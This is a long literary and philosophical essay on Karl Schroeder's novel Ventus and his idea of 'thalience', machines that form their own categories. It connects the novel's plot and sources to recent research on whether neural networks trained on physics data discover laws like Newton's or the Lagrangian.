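# Thalience in Karl Schroeder's Ventus: Machines That Form Their Own Categories

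## The novel and the meaning of "thalience"

The Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder coined the word "thalience" for his novel *Ventus* (Tor Books, 2000). It means, roughly, the capacity of an artificial mind to understand the world through its own categories instead of only repeating its makers' ideas. In the novel, thalient machines run an entire planet, and the people there have to live with the results.

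Schroeder (born 1962) comes from Brandon, Manitoba. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Schroeder, Karl* lists one earlier novel, *The Claus Effect* (1997), a satire about a vengeful Santa Claus that he wrote with David Nickle, so *Ventus* is his first solo novel. His later novels include a prequel to *Ventus*, *Lady of Mazes* (2005), and the five Virga books, set inside an enormous balloon of air in deep space. He also works as a futurist. In 2005 the Canadian army hired him to write a book-length story about a peacekeeping mission set about twenty years in the future.

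Schroeder wrote *Ventus* over seven years, off and on. He recalls in *Nanotech & AI meet high fantasy in my first novel* that he had already written several novels that no publisher bought, and he blamed his habit of guessing what readers might like. So he wrote one for himself, "a book I knew nobody would buy". When it was a third done, he mentioned it to David Hartwell at Tor, who told him to do exactly what he wanted with it. Hartwell later oversaw massive cuts to the 180,000-word manuscript. The New York Times Book Review listed the novel among its notable books of 2001. In August 2007 Schroeder released it as a free ebook on his website, under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone read and share it but not sell or adapt it.

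### What happens in *Ventus*

A thousand years before the story opens, intelligent machines called the Winds made the planet Ventus fit for humans. The Winds range in size from dust grains to moons. When the settlers arrived, the Winds did not recognise them as the people they had prepared the planet for, and destroyed their technology. The settlers' descendants live under kings and landowners, treat the Winds as gods, and divide life into animals, plants and mecha, or machine life.

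Jordan Mason, a seventeen-year-old stoneworker, starts to see through the eyes of a man named Armiger. Armiger is an agent of 3340, a hostile AI with godlike powers that has lost a long war against humanity. It sent him to take over the Winds, enslave the population and turn the planet into one ruthless mind. Calandria May, who fought in the war against 3340, has come to Ventus with her partner Axel Chan to destroy Armiger before he can bring 3340 back. She needs Jordan because his visions can lead her to Armiger.

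After that the sides become less distinct. Armiger spends time with a peasant woman and then with Galas, a queen losing a civil war, and their company changes what he wants. Jordan discovers that he can talk to the Winds, and that some of them favour humanity while others don't. Calandria's employer, a rival AI, sends warships to devastate the planet and make sure 3340 is gone. Human generals and intelligent moons join the final battle. Will Sargent writes in Terse Systems' *Thalience and the Semantic Web* that a compromise saves the colonists from extinction. Some Winds still use an older language that the colonists also used, which Sargent calls "Meditation", and the compromise is between Meditation and the thalience of the other Winds.

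The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the planet as a regimented dystopia in which machines give the orders. Schroeder has said that he wanted to write about how objects see other objects, and that the book was never really a warning about technology run amok. Both descriptions are partly right. Nobody on Ventus can invent an engine without interference, but the book also includes a scene in which Jordan sits by a lake and hears the waves come in, each with its own name.

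### Ontology, at the supermarket and on Ventus

Here, "ontology" is meant as programmers use it, for the set of kinds of thing that a mind or a program takes the world to contain. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists.

The program in a supermarket self-checkout till has categories for products, prices, payments and the weight on a scale. If a shopper puts down a tin of soup without scanning it, the till announces an unexpected item in the bagging area. It makes the same announcement if a toddler leans on the scale. The scale works correctly, but the program has no category for a child, so it can only register the toddler as a weight without a barcode.

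People have ontologies too, and the first chapter shows Jordan's. In the authorised Spanish translation of Schroeder's *Ventus* (2023), a visiting official arrives in a steam carriage and calls it a machine. Jordan finds this odd, because the carriage doesn't move unless somebody puts logs under the boiler, and to him it looks like an ordinary stove with nothing mechanical about it. He lives among mecha, and they have shaped his idea of what a machine is. Soon afterwards one of them, a mass of liquid silver that has burrowed into the wall his men are repairing, flows over a workman's head and starts to suffocate him. Jordan realises that the creature is trying to seal off water and is reacting to the man's sweat. He soaks himself, draws the silver onto his own body and jumps into a pool. The creature treats a man as a leak, which is a small example of the settlers' problem.

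The till got its categories from the engineers who programmed it. A thalient machine would have worked out its own.

### Three passages from the novel

The novel's epigraph introduces the worry behind the word "thalience". Schroeder attributes the epigraph to *The Successor to Science*, a book he invented, along with its author, Marjorie Cadille, and dated March 2076. Cadille casts the computer as Frankenstein's monster, which has begun to speak, and asks where its words are coming from. The wisdom may be ours, "merely repeated at our request", or something else may be speaking, a voice that people have always dreamed of hearing.

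Cadille asks the question without answering it, and the choice of monster makes it harder than it looks. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature learns language by eavesdropping on a family of cottagers, and every word he has came from human beings. Yet when he pleads with Frankenstein for a companion, it would be strange to insist that the cottagers are the ones speaking. The fact that a speaker got his words from others therefore can't be enough to show that he is only repeating them.

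A second invented document, the Hamburg Manifesto, defines thalience as an attempt to let nature speak "without that voice being ours in disguise". FoAM's *Thalience*, a page in the online library of an arts and research network, preserves the wording. The manifesto's second sentence makes a rather different claim, that thalience is "the only way" for an AI to ground its identity in something truly independent of its creator.

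It isn't obvious how the second sentence follows from the first, since the first concerns rivers and rocks and the second concerns the selfhood of computers. One possible connection is that an AI built to serve people will understand itself as a servant, an assistant or a tool, which are all roles that people wrote. An AI that speaks for a river can understand itself through the river instead. This reading makes the manifesto intelligible, but it doesn't show that speaking for nature is the *only* way.

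*The interesting question of thalience* (2009), Jo Walton's review of the novel for Reactor, quotes the remaining passage, which describes thalience from the machine's side. In this passage, thalience is an AI's dream of being self-determined and no longer fearing that its every thought is "just the regurgitation of some human's thoughts". The novel calls this the Pinocchio Change.

The Pinocchio name only half fits. Like Pinocchio, the AI is a made thing that wants to stop being one. But Pinocchio wants to become a real boy, and so more like the man who carved him, while the AI wants to be less like its makers. It is also somewhat ironic that the AI has to use a human fairy tale to name its wish for thoughts of its own. And its dream of independence is weak evidence that it is independent, since it could have picked up the fear of being a parrot from human books.

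Years after the novel, Schroeder gave another explanation of thalience, describing it as what you get from entities that are clearly objects but behave in ways supposedly open only to subjects, meaning things with a point of view. He told FactorDaily, an Indian news site, that aliens would count as thalient too. That stretches the Hamburg definition a little, because an alien never had a human creator to repeat and so already has the independence that an AI must achieve.

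### Silent Thalia

According to the Spanish translator's introduction to Schroeder, the novel explains "thalience" as a deliberate allusion to "silent Thalia", the Muse of nature. Walton gives the same derivation and adds that on Ventus the Muse finally has a voice.

In the usual Greek scheme, Thalia is the Muse of comedy and idyllic poetry, not the Muse of nature. She is a cheerful young woman who wears ivy and carries a comic mask, and she has no reputation for silence. She does have some link with nature, since idylls are poems of country life and her name comes from a verb that means to flourish or to be green.

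The silence probably has a later source. Late Roman and Renaissance writers liked to match the nine Muses to the heavenly spheres, each of which was supposed to sound a note, but there were only eight spheres. Haar, in *The Frontispiece of Gafori's Practica Musicae (1496)*, traces the standard solution to the Latin author Martianus Capella. In Martianus's account, the Muses go up to take their places in the sky, but the swan that should carry Thalia refuses the load and leaves for its home waters, so she stays behind, sitting in a field of flowers. Thalia is therefore matched with the earth, which does not move and so makes no sound in the version of cosmic music that Renaissance theorists took from Cicero. The scheme spread beyond books on music. Meyer Baer (1970) describes a chapel at Rimini whose decoration pairs Thalia with the earth as the lowest sphere.

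We can only guess whether Schroeder had this tradition in mind, but it suits his purpose much better than the comic mask does. It fits a story in which the ground begins to talk because its Muse belongs to the ground, sits among flowers and is the only one of her sisters with no note to sing.

### Three ideas in one word

The passages use "thalience" for three ideas that need not occur together. The first is a mind with its own *categories*, which sorts the world in a way that nobody taught it. The second is a mind with its own *identity*, which does not take its sense of what it is from its maker. The third is nature with a *voice*, where the river or the forest speaks for itself instead of the engineer speaking for it.

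Suppose the builders of a sorting robot in a recycling plant give it no list of materials. They let it handle rubbish for a month and reward it for every item it lifts without dropping. By the end it sorts everything into forty groups, and group 17 contains wet cardboard, leather gloves and banana skins. English has no noun for that class of object, but the category is useful because limp things that slide out of a gripper need a different grip. The robot has formed a category of its own, although its builders chose the goal. It has no view about what kind of thing it is itself, doesn't worry about whether its thoughts are original, and doesn't speak for nature.

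The other traits are just as easy to separate. A signpost on a forest trail can play a recording that begins "I am an oak", which gives the tree a voice of a kind, but a park ranger wrote the script. The Hamburg Manifesto criticizes exactly this disguise. Most people have an identity without original categories. Adults get nearly all their concepts from parents, teachers and an existing language, and nobody concludes that they have no self.

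This last case is awkward for the manifesto's "only way", because if children can grow into independent people using inherited concepts, an AI might become independent that way too. A defender of the manifesto could reply that children's inherited concepts fit them because earlier people with the same kind of body and needs worked them out. "Hungry", "home" and "mother" describe the child's own life. An AI that inherits these concepts gets a vocabulary for a life it doesn't lead, and may need new words before it can think accurately about itself. That is a decent reason to expect an independent AI to coin some categories, but it falls well short of showing that the AI must speak for nature.

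The three ideas appear together in the novel because of what the Winds are. They live in the sand, the trees and the water, and part of their job is to say what each thing is. When grains of sand become rock and rock becomes brick, the Winds inside have to revise their account of themselves, and, as Sargent explains in Terse Systems, they invent a word if no existing one fits. For such a machine, making a category is almost the same act as settling its own identity, and because the machine is spread through the landscape, what it says also passes for the landscape's voice. Neither the recycling robot nor any ordinary computer is in that position, so the novel makes the three ideas look more closely connected than they are.

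The word is used even more loosely outside the novel. The Spanish translator's introduction quotes a dictionary entry that defines thalience as the property of an object that knows what and where it is and can report this to nearby objects. The introduction adds that some people in artificial intelligence use the term for the way networks of many small devices organise themselves. A shipping container with a satellite tracker and a radio tag would come close to meeting the dictionary's definition, since it can broadcast that it is a refrigerated container in Rotterdam. But the shipping company decided what counts as a refrigerated container, and the tag repeats what the company put into it, which is what the AI in the Pinocchio passage dreads doing.

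The description from Project Hieroglyph, an Arizona State University venture that brings science fiction writers together with researchers, is closer to the book. It credits Schroeder with a concept about engineered systems that could generate their own categories for understanding the world. This is the narrowest of the three ideas, and it explains the harm on Ventus. The settlers were in trouble because the Winds had put them in a category that no human had written, not because the Winds had a voice.

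## How the Winds came to class people as wildlife

The Winds' classification of people as wildlife ruined the settlers, but it came out of a plan to help them. In *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus*, Schroeder explains that the planet's designers wanted a technology that would dissolve into everything and investigate it from the inside. The machines in a tree, for example, would work out that it was a tree. Each object would then tell the settlers what it could do for them. In Schroeder's examples, a stone says, "I am flint, you can build a fire with me", and a herb says that it is mint and that people can eat it.

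Such advice could have kept newcomers alive when they couldn't tell one local plant from another. The designers also put the information in the objects themselves so that it couldn't become a separate world of its own. In chapter 37 of Schroeder's novel, Axel visits the Archipelago, the human civilisation that includes Earth, and finds that most people there care more about their simulated worlds than about the physical one. He comes to admire the designers of Ventus for attaching each piece of information to the thing it describes.

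The flint's announcement contains two categories, "flint" and "you". A stone can't tell anyone what it is good for without some idea of who is asking, because its uses depend on the user. If the machines were going to work out for themselves what everything on the planet was, they would eventually have to work out what a settler was too.

### Sand, bricks and waves

It would have been hard to write the machines' categories in advance because Ventus kept changing. According to Schroeder, the whole system grew from a package of microscopic builders that weighed less than twenty kilograms, and for a long time most of the planet must have been turning into something else. For example, a geologist would call a lava field with its first crust of lichen "rock", but a machine that has to turn it into a meadow needs to know that it will be soil in two hundred years if it doesn't dry out. English has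 no noun for something in that state.

The machines had to be able to invent categories to do their job. Sargent writes in Terse Systems that the Winds revised their concepts several times before they could manage a planet's ecology. He finds it ironic that the conceptual change that ruined the settlers was also necessary to make the planet habitable for them.

A new word is useful to a machine only if its neighbours adopt it. When Sargent's sand becomes rock and then brick, the Winds inside pass each new word around until they agree on it. A chemist could do without the word "brick", because a brick is only baked earth, but it is a separate kind of thing to somebody who cares what things are *for*, and the designers had built the machines to care about that.

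Sargent adds that a person can pick up a single grain and talk to it but can't talk to the desert, whose mind is spread across billions of grains. Schroeder reprints this passage on his page about the novel, so he presumably agrees with it.

The scene at the lake shows the same process at high speed. Jordan follows a single wave as it breaks around a rock, and "as the wave split, so did its voice". Each of the small voices then vanishes in the turbulence, crying out in something close to delight. A list written in advance could have included "wave", but it couldn't have named each of those fragments, which last for about a second. The scene is lovely but slightly ominous, because on Ventus a thing seems to keep its identity only as long as it keeps its form, and people, unlike the waves, generally mind losing theirs.

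### The settlers arrive

By the time the settlers landed, the Winds had plenty of practice at deciding what things were, and they quickly classified the settlers too. Schroeder doesn't give their reasoning, but it isn't hard to reconstruct. To the machines in a lake or a meadow, a human being is a large, warm omnivore that drinks, eats plants and animals, leaves droppings and lights fires. Nothing in that description identifies humans as the planet's intended owners. An ecosystem has room for large omnivores, and the Winds set about "efficiently", as Schroeder puts it, fitting people into it.

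The settlers' machines had no such place. They dug, burned and built on orders that didn't come from the Winds. Schroeder calls them "competing technologies". The Winds destroyed them all and left the settlers in the stone age.

The Winds don't seem to have banned all tools. By Jordan's time, soldiers carry muskets, armies signal to each other by semaphore, and a visiting official has a steam carriage, although one of Jordan's workmen wants to smash it before it attracts attention. Presumably the Winds judge a device by what it does to the ecosystem, not by whether people would call it a machine.

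According to Schroeder, the Winds did see the settlers, only "not as they wanted to be seen". Similarly, a patient's immune system detects a transplanted kidney but responds to it as foreign tissue, although the surgeon put it there to save the patient's life. The usual summary is instead that the Winds ignored the settlers or failed to recognise them. Walton says in Reactor that the Winds "didn't recognise them", which is certainly how it felt to the settlers.

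The Winds had noticed the settlers and classed them as wildlife, so a stronger radio signal would not have helped. The Winds would have treated the transmitter as more noisy equipment and destroyed it. A stronger signal might have helped if the Winds had missed the settlers.

Their vocabulary a thousand years later is still a medical one. When they come looking for Armiger, they call him "the pathology".

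### Mediation and the Swans

Not all the Winds think this way. The older, friendlier scheme is called Mediation. Sargent, in Terse Systems, spells it "Meditation", but this must be a slip, because the Spanish translation of Schroeder's novel has *Mediación*, and "Mediation" suits a system whose job was to go between people and things.

Sargent treats Mediation as a "language-game", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a way of using words within a shared activity. In the novel, Mediation is also a faction with territory and troops, made up of the Winds that manage rock and water. These include the desals, which run the planet's desalination works. The faction's members want to serve people. Their stronghold is the Titans' Gates, a pair of mountains that hide the machinery controlling a continent's water table. They are opposed by the Diadem Swans, huge ribbons of light that patrol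 the sky and are named after the planet's moon. By this point in the book, the characters call the Swans' side "Thalience".

The Swans haven't always wanted to be rid of people. In chapter 39, a priest asks them why the Winds have been silent for centuries, and they reply that they never stopped talking but people wouldn't listen. They say they had been trying to complete themselves for generations and had thought humans might be the key. Now that the work is finished, they no longer have to put up with humans. Jordan later gives a less flattering version, in which the Swans have given up on whatever they were looking for and are bitter about it. In both versions, "wildlife" only partly describes how they saw people. For a long time people were wildlife worth studying, and by the end, Jordan says, Thalience regards them as vermin.

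Schroeder deliberately makes it hard to conclude that Mediation is the good side. In chapter 38, Mediation sends Jordan and his companion Tamsin an escort of several hundred wild animals, which it controls like puppets. A jaguar lies down by their fire and takes a bone from Tamsin's hand, and she cries because it feels like a blessing. The next day, a bear in the escort tears out the throat of the gazelle trotting beside it, and the other animals part around the body and walk on.

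Jordan asks whether the designers meant people to treat every living thing this way. He says that if Mediation wants to go back to that, he can understand where Thalience comes from. He suspects that Thalience really loves the life on Ventus, and he isn't so sure that Mediation does. This is a serious point in the rebels' favour, because a scheme in which flint and mint exist to be useful to people might not be good for a gazelle.

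### Jordan as go-between

Jordan can get through to the Winds, when almost nobody else can, partly because he has implants that transmit to them. But Armiger has copied those implants exactly and still can't command the Winds. In chapter 42, Jordan and the offworlders work out that the Winds also check for the right DNA, which Armiger, as an artificial being, probably lacks. Jordan says that Armiger has the transmitter but not the password. When one of the offworlders suggests that the Winds aren't listening, Jordan tells her that they hear what he says and answer.

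With both the transmitter and the password, Jordan finally gets the service the designers intended. He calls up heat when he stops for the night. He can close his eyes and open a book from Mediation's library, and he realises that every stone and grain of sand holds such knowledge. For centuries people had gone hungry in a world that would have helped them if they had been able to speak to it.

Even the friendly Winds don't obey Jordan simply because he is human. Mediation offers to heal his saddle soreness but won't heal Tamsin's, because it only heals people who can talk to it. It values Jordan as a link to its original programming, which sounds like what the designers intended. But when he asks it to put passwords on the controls of the Titans' Gates, it agrees because it considers him a Wind.

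His success also complicates Sargent's remark about the desert. In chapter 44, the Titans' Gates, which are much larger than a dune, speak to Jordan and hand him control. But his dealings with them are closer to giving orders than to having a conversation. Commands on Ventus pass down a strict hierarchy, and each layer of machines needs a digital signature from the layer above. Meanings spread between peers by agreement, so someone with the right credentials can command a mountain without learning anything about how it sees the world.

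Armiger has been carrying a hidden seed of 3340, and it sprouts in the valley below the Gates. Within minutes 3340 breaks the Winds' codes, paralyses Mediation and orders the Swans to destroy themselves, and they fall burning out of the sky. But 3340 has no way of guessing Jordan's passwords, the first two of which are his sister's name and "steam wagon", and Jordan refuses to give it the controls when it demands them.

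The compromise at the end of the novel ensures that people will survive on Ventus, but Sargent, writing in Terse Systems, doesn't think the two sides come to understand each other. He compares the outcome to Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, in which scientists spend generations studying an ocean that is plainly alive and never find any common ground with it.

### What Calandria hears

One human character, Calandria, does become a Wind. The Swans capture her and remake her as the White Wind, a white-furred creature that runs like a cat and can stand up like a woman. Chapter 39 opens from her point of view. She is delighted, and she hears the whole world singing. In quiet moments she can curl up around an interesting stone and listen to the music of thought around her, and she laughs to remember that she once took it for meaningless babble.

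A few pages later, the priest says that when he recited the holy scriptures to the Swans, they asked him what that babble was. People and Winds each hear the other's speech as noise, and the Spanish translation uses the same word, *cháchara*, for both.

Calandria's experience is good evidence that there was music to hear all along, but weaker evidence that it is as beautiful as she finds it, because the Swans who sing it also built her ears. She can't disobey them, although she doesn't have to obey unthinkingly. While she runs, she sings one of Ariel's songs from *The Tempest*. The choice is apt because Ariel, a spirit, spends most of the play serving a magician and asking to be freed. When Armiger wounds her, she curses the Swans and is briefly Calandria again.

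She is also relevant to Sargent's main claim in Terse Systems, that the Winds and the settlers are divided by their concepts and not their language. He compares this with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the official language would let the hero, Winston, say that Big Brother is "ungood", but Sargent says it would never occur to Winston to say it. This is not quite right, since Winston writes "Down with Big Brother" in his diary in the first chapter. Orwell also thought the restriction came partly from vocabulary. He writes in the appendix that a speaker could make the statement but couldn't argue for it, because the language no longer had the necessary words.

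Still, the priest's conversation with the Swans supports Sargent. They understand each other's sentences but make no progress, so a dictionary wouldn't help. When the priest says that he is listening, the Swans reply that they are asking him to speak even now and he isn't speaking.

Other scenes fit his view less well. When the White Wind takes command of the army fighting Queen Galas, its general, Lavin, wants to ask what will happen to the queen but keeps quiet because he is sure the creature wouldn't understand the question. But the creature is Calandria, who was human until recently, and when she catches Galas she jokes about the queen's lost throne. Later, Lavin begs the Swans to turn back for a body he believes is the queen's. They tell him that they have a schedule to keep and that his queen isn't important. The answer is cruel, but it shows that the Swans understand that he has a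 queen and wants to go to her.

So concepts explain part of the barrier, and the rest comes from loyalties and priorities. Calandria also shows that one person can hold both human and Wind concepts. When she meets Axel in the forest, she remembers him well enough to hug him, and she hands him back his gun while she is still hearing the music.

### Did the new categories cause the harm?

Schroeder attributes the disaster to machines that invented categories too well, but an odd category does harm only through what a machine does with it. The recycling robot that groups leather gloves with banana skins is harmless as long as its job is to lift them. If its job were to compost everything in that group, it would ruin the gloves.

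The Winds do have a job of that kind. Under the rule given in chapter 38 of Schroeder's novel, no Wind can refuse an order that protects the planet's ecological template, but once the template is safe, the Winds may do as they please. This rule explains much of their behavior without thalience. The Publishers Weekly review of the novel says that the Winds "squelch" whatever unbalances their perfectly groomed environment, and the Kirkus review says that they act only against technology that threatens the balance. Neither review mentions new categories, and the destruction makes sense without them, since the Winds could know what people are and still destroy their technology to protect the environment.

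Because the Winds' new categories classed the settlers as wildlife, the settlers had no say. The designers wanted a healthy ecosystem because people were going to live in it. If the Winds had recognised the settlers as those people, they would have had some reason to weigh a tractor against a meadow, or at least to listen to an argument about it. So the fixed task explains most of the attack on the machines, and the new categories explain why the owners couldn't call it off. Both would have been only a nuisance if the Winds had not been so powerful.

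The fixed task that led to the settlers losing their machines also helped keep their descendants alive. According to chapter 38, the Swans would have tried to wipe out all human life on Ventus if they had found an ecologically safe way to do it. But people had been part of the ecosystem for a thousand years, and the Swans couldn't simply remove them.

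## Schroeder's proposal for machines that do science in their own terms

In an essay on his website, Schroeder argues that people should want machines with their own categories, despite what the Winds did to the settlers, because such machines could do science. The essay presents thalience as a "successor to science", as does the invented book in the novel's epigraph.

In the passage that FoAM preserves, the essay's thought experiment starts with a robot that stacks blocks and knocks them over. It does physics experiments and builds an internal model of the world from the results. Later robots try harder experiments. Schroeder then supposes that the robots can build copies of themselves, and he sends them to the Moon to "go nuts". There they share their findings and refine their models without human researchers.

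Robots on the Moon would learn from different experiences than ours. On Earth a hammer falls faster than a feather, and for many centuries scholars followed Aristotle in thinking that heavier things naturally fall faster. When the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon in 1971, they landed together, because there was no air to slow the feather. A robot that had only worked there could quickly learn that heavy and light things fall at the same rate. But it would never encounter wind, waves or running water, and it might never need the concept of a fluid.

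Schroeder expects the robots' physics to be as good as ours. The Spanish translator's preface to his novel quotes him as saying that machines free to invent their own meanings would get the same results from the same inputs. He wonders whether people could understand the theory. Unfamiliar concepts might not prevent this, since every physics student has to learn some, such as entropy. The theory's size could be a bigger obstacle. If the robots' law of falling bodies had a million terms, each of them simple, nobody could hold it in mind, and people would have to take its predictions on trust.

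Schroeder told FactorDaily that the probes and rovers now exploring other planets are potentially thalient. For now, they follow algorithms that people wrote. He asks whether their knowledge would still be "ours" once they could evolve their own responses to new situations.

### A test for parrots

Gautham Shenoy, who interviewed Schroeder for FactorDaily, writes that thalience could also help determine whether a non-human mind is really independent or is a "parrot" that tells researchers what they expect to hear.

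Researchers have had this problem with animals. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number, and that he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Robots alone on the Moon couldn't rely on such cues because no questioner would be there to give them.

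Schroeder doesn't explain how to judge the results of the test. The obvious way is to give the robots no human concepts and check whether they develop different ones that predict just as well. A robot that did so would have a good claim to a view of its own. But a robot that produced Newton's law of gravity might be independent too. Someone might have programmed the law into it, or it might have found the law because the law works. Historians now think Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, although Newton's friends accused Leibniz of copying.

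Human concepts are also hard to keep out. Anyone who gives a robot blocks has already decided that the world it studies will come in separate solid pieces. An ordinary colour camera records red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor.

AI scientists built on language models are a particularly poor test of Schroeder's proposal. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, note that fully automated research systems are starting to be built around such models. A language model learns from human writing, including physics textbooks. It may well discover something that no human knew, but it starts with "mass", "energy" and "field" already in its vocabulary.

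### Orbits, board games and pendulums

A network trained only on numbers is a better subject. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on planetary orbits instead of text. It had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and its training data covered ten million simulated solar systems. When predicting where planets would go next in solar systems outside its training data, it scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

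The researchers wanted to know whether it had also found the law behind the orbits. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns, but Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers gave the network some examples of the correct forces and trained it to predict the rest. Then they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers on five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on the distance between a planet and its sun. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

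The network behind the five formulas probably had a patchwork of rules of thumb, as Vafa and colleagues conclude, rather than an alien physics. The formulas alone can't settle this, because the search program could use only the masses and the distance, so a network with a coherent theory about other quantities might also have produced gibberish. In a further test, the researchers trained the network on a hundred small artificial tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in very similar ones. This suggests that the network could predict orbits without having a theory of them, human or otherwise.

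*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network failed to find gravity, and its subtitle attributes what transformers learn to "inductive biases", a learner's built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law in 2023 from a network with a modified architecture. This complicates the parrot test, because engineers can influence a network's conclusions through its design even if they never train it on human text.

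The best candidate for a machine category in the work of Vafa and colleagues comes from the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move, and then to reconstruct the board from the list of moves so far. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have grouped positions by what a player could do next. A human player, who also cares about who is winning, would see the real and reconstructed boards as quite different. Like the recycling robot's class of limp objects, the grouping is odd but useful for a task that people chose.

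Fu and colleagues asked whether networks trained separately on the same physics would arrive at the same theory. Their networks received positions and velocities from simple systems, such as a weight on a spring, a pendulum and an orbiting body, and had to predict the accelerations. For each system, a network learned one function of position and velocity. It predicted accelerations by weighting 172 candidate terms, most built from that function's derivatives.

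Physicists have two classic theories of this form. The Hamiltonian function adds a system's kinetic energy T to its potential energy V, while the Lagrangian, for ordinary systems, subtracts one from the other:

H = T + V

L = T − V

Each theory has its own equations for deriving the motion from the function. The networks could end up with either theory, or with something else.

Fifty networks with different random starting points had strongly correlated internal activity on each of four systems, which suggests that they mostly learned similar descriptions. When the researchers trained networks on only the simplest systems, over 90% of them learned something like a Hamiltonian. When the researchers added harder systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

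The networks' theories were complicated at first. One network trained only on the weight on a spring used 42 significant terms, where a physicist needs one. Most of the terms rose and fell together, so they amounted to much the same theory written many times over, though to a reader the result would have looked like the unintelligible machine physics that Schroeder wonders about. When the networks were trained on more systems with the same set of parameters, the number of significant terms fell.

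Schroeder's Moon robots would share their findings, so their agreement might only show that an idea had spread. These networks never communicated, which makes their agreement more impressive. But Fu and colleagues gave them all the same coordinates and the same 172 terms. Fu and colleagues also sorted the learned functions by whether the two energies had the same sign or opposite signs, so a network with a third kind of theory would still have been counted as Lagrangian or Hamiltonian. A closer check on the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, does support the Lagrangian reading, with a fit of 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

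### The aircraft and the thing in itself

Schroeder also thinks machines can settle an old argument about whether knowledge is ever objective. He told FactorDaily that a self-flying aircraft embodies a theory of aerodynamics, and that it couldn't take off, fly and land without a human if that theory were "merely a human artifact". Since aircraft can do this, he concludes that objective knowledge is possible.

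The argument works against the view that aerodynamics is only a story engineers tell each other, since a plane doesn't stay up because people agree that it should. But the theory's success doesn't show that the world contains the things it describes. Aerodynamics usually treats air as a continuous fluid, and planes fly well on that simplification, although air is made of separate molecules with empty space between them. The orbit network is another reason for caution, since it made very accurate predictions without embodying anything like Newton's theory.

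Later in the interview, Schroeder weakens his own example by suggesting that machines might develop a physics of flight that doesn't use our ideas of particles, flow and energy. If that physics kept planes in the air as well as ours does, its predictions would be objective, but "flow" might be a human construct after all.

Schroeder next challenges Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us, in forms that our own minds supply, such as space and time, so we can't know what a thing is in itself. Schroeder replies in FactorDaily by asking, "why not give that thing a voice of its own?" He says an alien or an AI would literally be "the Other given voice".

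Kant could answer this appealing reply. On Ventus, the voice in a stone belongs to a machine that has examined the stone, and the machine knows the stone as it appears to a machine. Kant allowed that other thinking beings might perceive the world differently from us, so the robots on the Moon are consistent with his view. Counting the machine as part of the stone doesn't solve the problem, because Kant thought that people know even themselves only as they appear to themselves, and the same might be true of a talking stone.

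A second observer can still show us which parts of our picture depend on us. Many flowers that look plain yellow to people have ultraviolet markings that bees can see, and we can learn from this difference without knowing what the flower is in itself. Similarly, if robots that had never heard of energy developed a very similar concept, we would have more reason to think that energy isn't a quirk of human minds. The robots might seem to be merely repeating our ideas, but their agreement would be the best evidence that our physics is objective, provided we could be sure that nobody had taught them the concept.

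### Choosing a favourite

Schroeder told FactorDaily that if the robots instead came back with a theory quite unlike ours that predicted equally well, people could choose the model they found most appealing, for aesthetic or spiritual reasons. He thinks we are already in this position with quantum mechanics and relativity, which he calls equally "true" but contradictory, and says that perhaps we should ask "which one is your favourite".

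A reader of the essay objected to this example in *Thalience and transapient perspective*, a 2013 discussion on the forum of Orion's Arm, a shared science fiction universe. The reader points out that the two theories mostly describe the universe at very different scales, so they aren't rival accounts of the same thing. Satellite navigation needs both, because the satellites carry atomic clocks, which depend on quantum physics, and engineers have to correct the clocks for relativity. If engineers used only the theory they preferred, the system would soon give drivers wrong directions.

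The Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian are closer to what Schroeder needs, because both can describe the same pendulum. Physicists choose between them for convenience, but they can usually translate one into the other, so the choice matters little. The rival interpretations of quantum mechanics suit him better. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps branching. In pilot-wave theory, there is one world, in which a wave guides the particles. The two make the same predictions for ordinary laboratory experiments. Physicists have favourites, but most of those who argue about the interpretations think they are arguing about which one is true.

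The reader in *Thalience and transapient perspective* would first apply Occam's razor, which favours the theory with fewer assumptions. If theories are still tied, people may pick the one they like, as long as they remember that the others are just as likely to be right. This seems sensible, since a sailor can prefer the Mercator map because it makes compass courses easy to plot, without believing that Greenland is as big as Africa. Schroeder goes further and talks about choosing what to *believe*.

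Shenoy raises a different objection in FactorDaily, that human bias returns later if people choose among the machines' models to suit their aesthetic, moral or personal needs. Schroeder agrees that thalience "circles back around to humanity", but he says that by then we are no longer dealing with "merely" human insights. He adds that what matters is how well a model predicts physical events.

Schroeder's answer deals with part of the problem. If only accurate models reach the final choice, nobody can choose an inaccurate one because they like it, but bias can still do harm in the choice among accurate ones. Suppose two models predict the behaviour of farm animals equally well, and one includes pain while the other includes only reflexes. A farmer who wants to house many animals cheaply would have a strong reason to prefer the second. There might be moral reasons to choose the first, but Schroeder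 doesn't say whose needs should take priority.

In another passage of the essay, quoted in the preface to his novel, Schroeder defines thalience as the art of choosing, from equally valid models of the universe, the one with the most human face. In the novel's Hamburg Manifesto, thalience was supposed to give nature a voice that wasn't ours in disguise. The two definitions fit together as stages, with machines making the models and people choosing among them. But if people always keep the most human-looking model, they will throw out the strangest ones, which were the reason for sending robots to the Moon.

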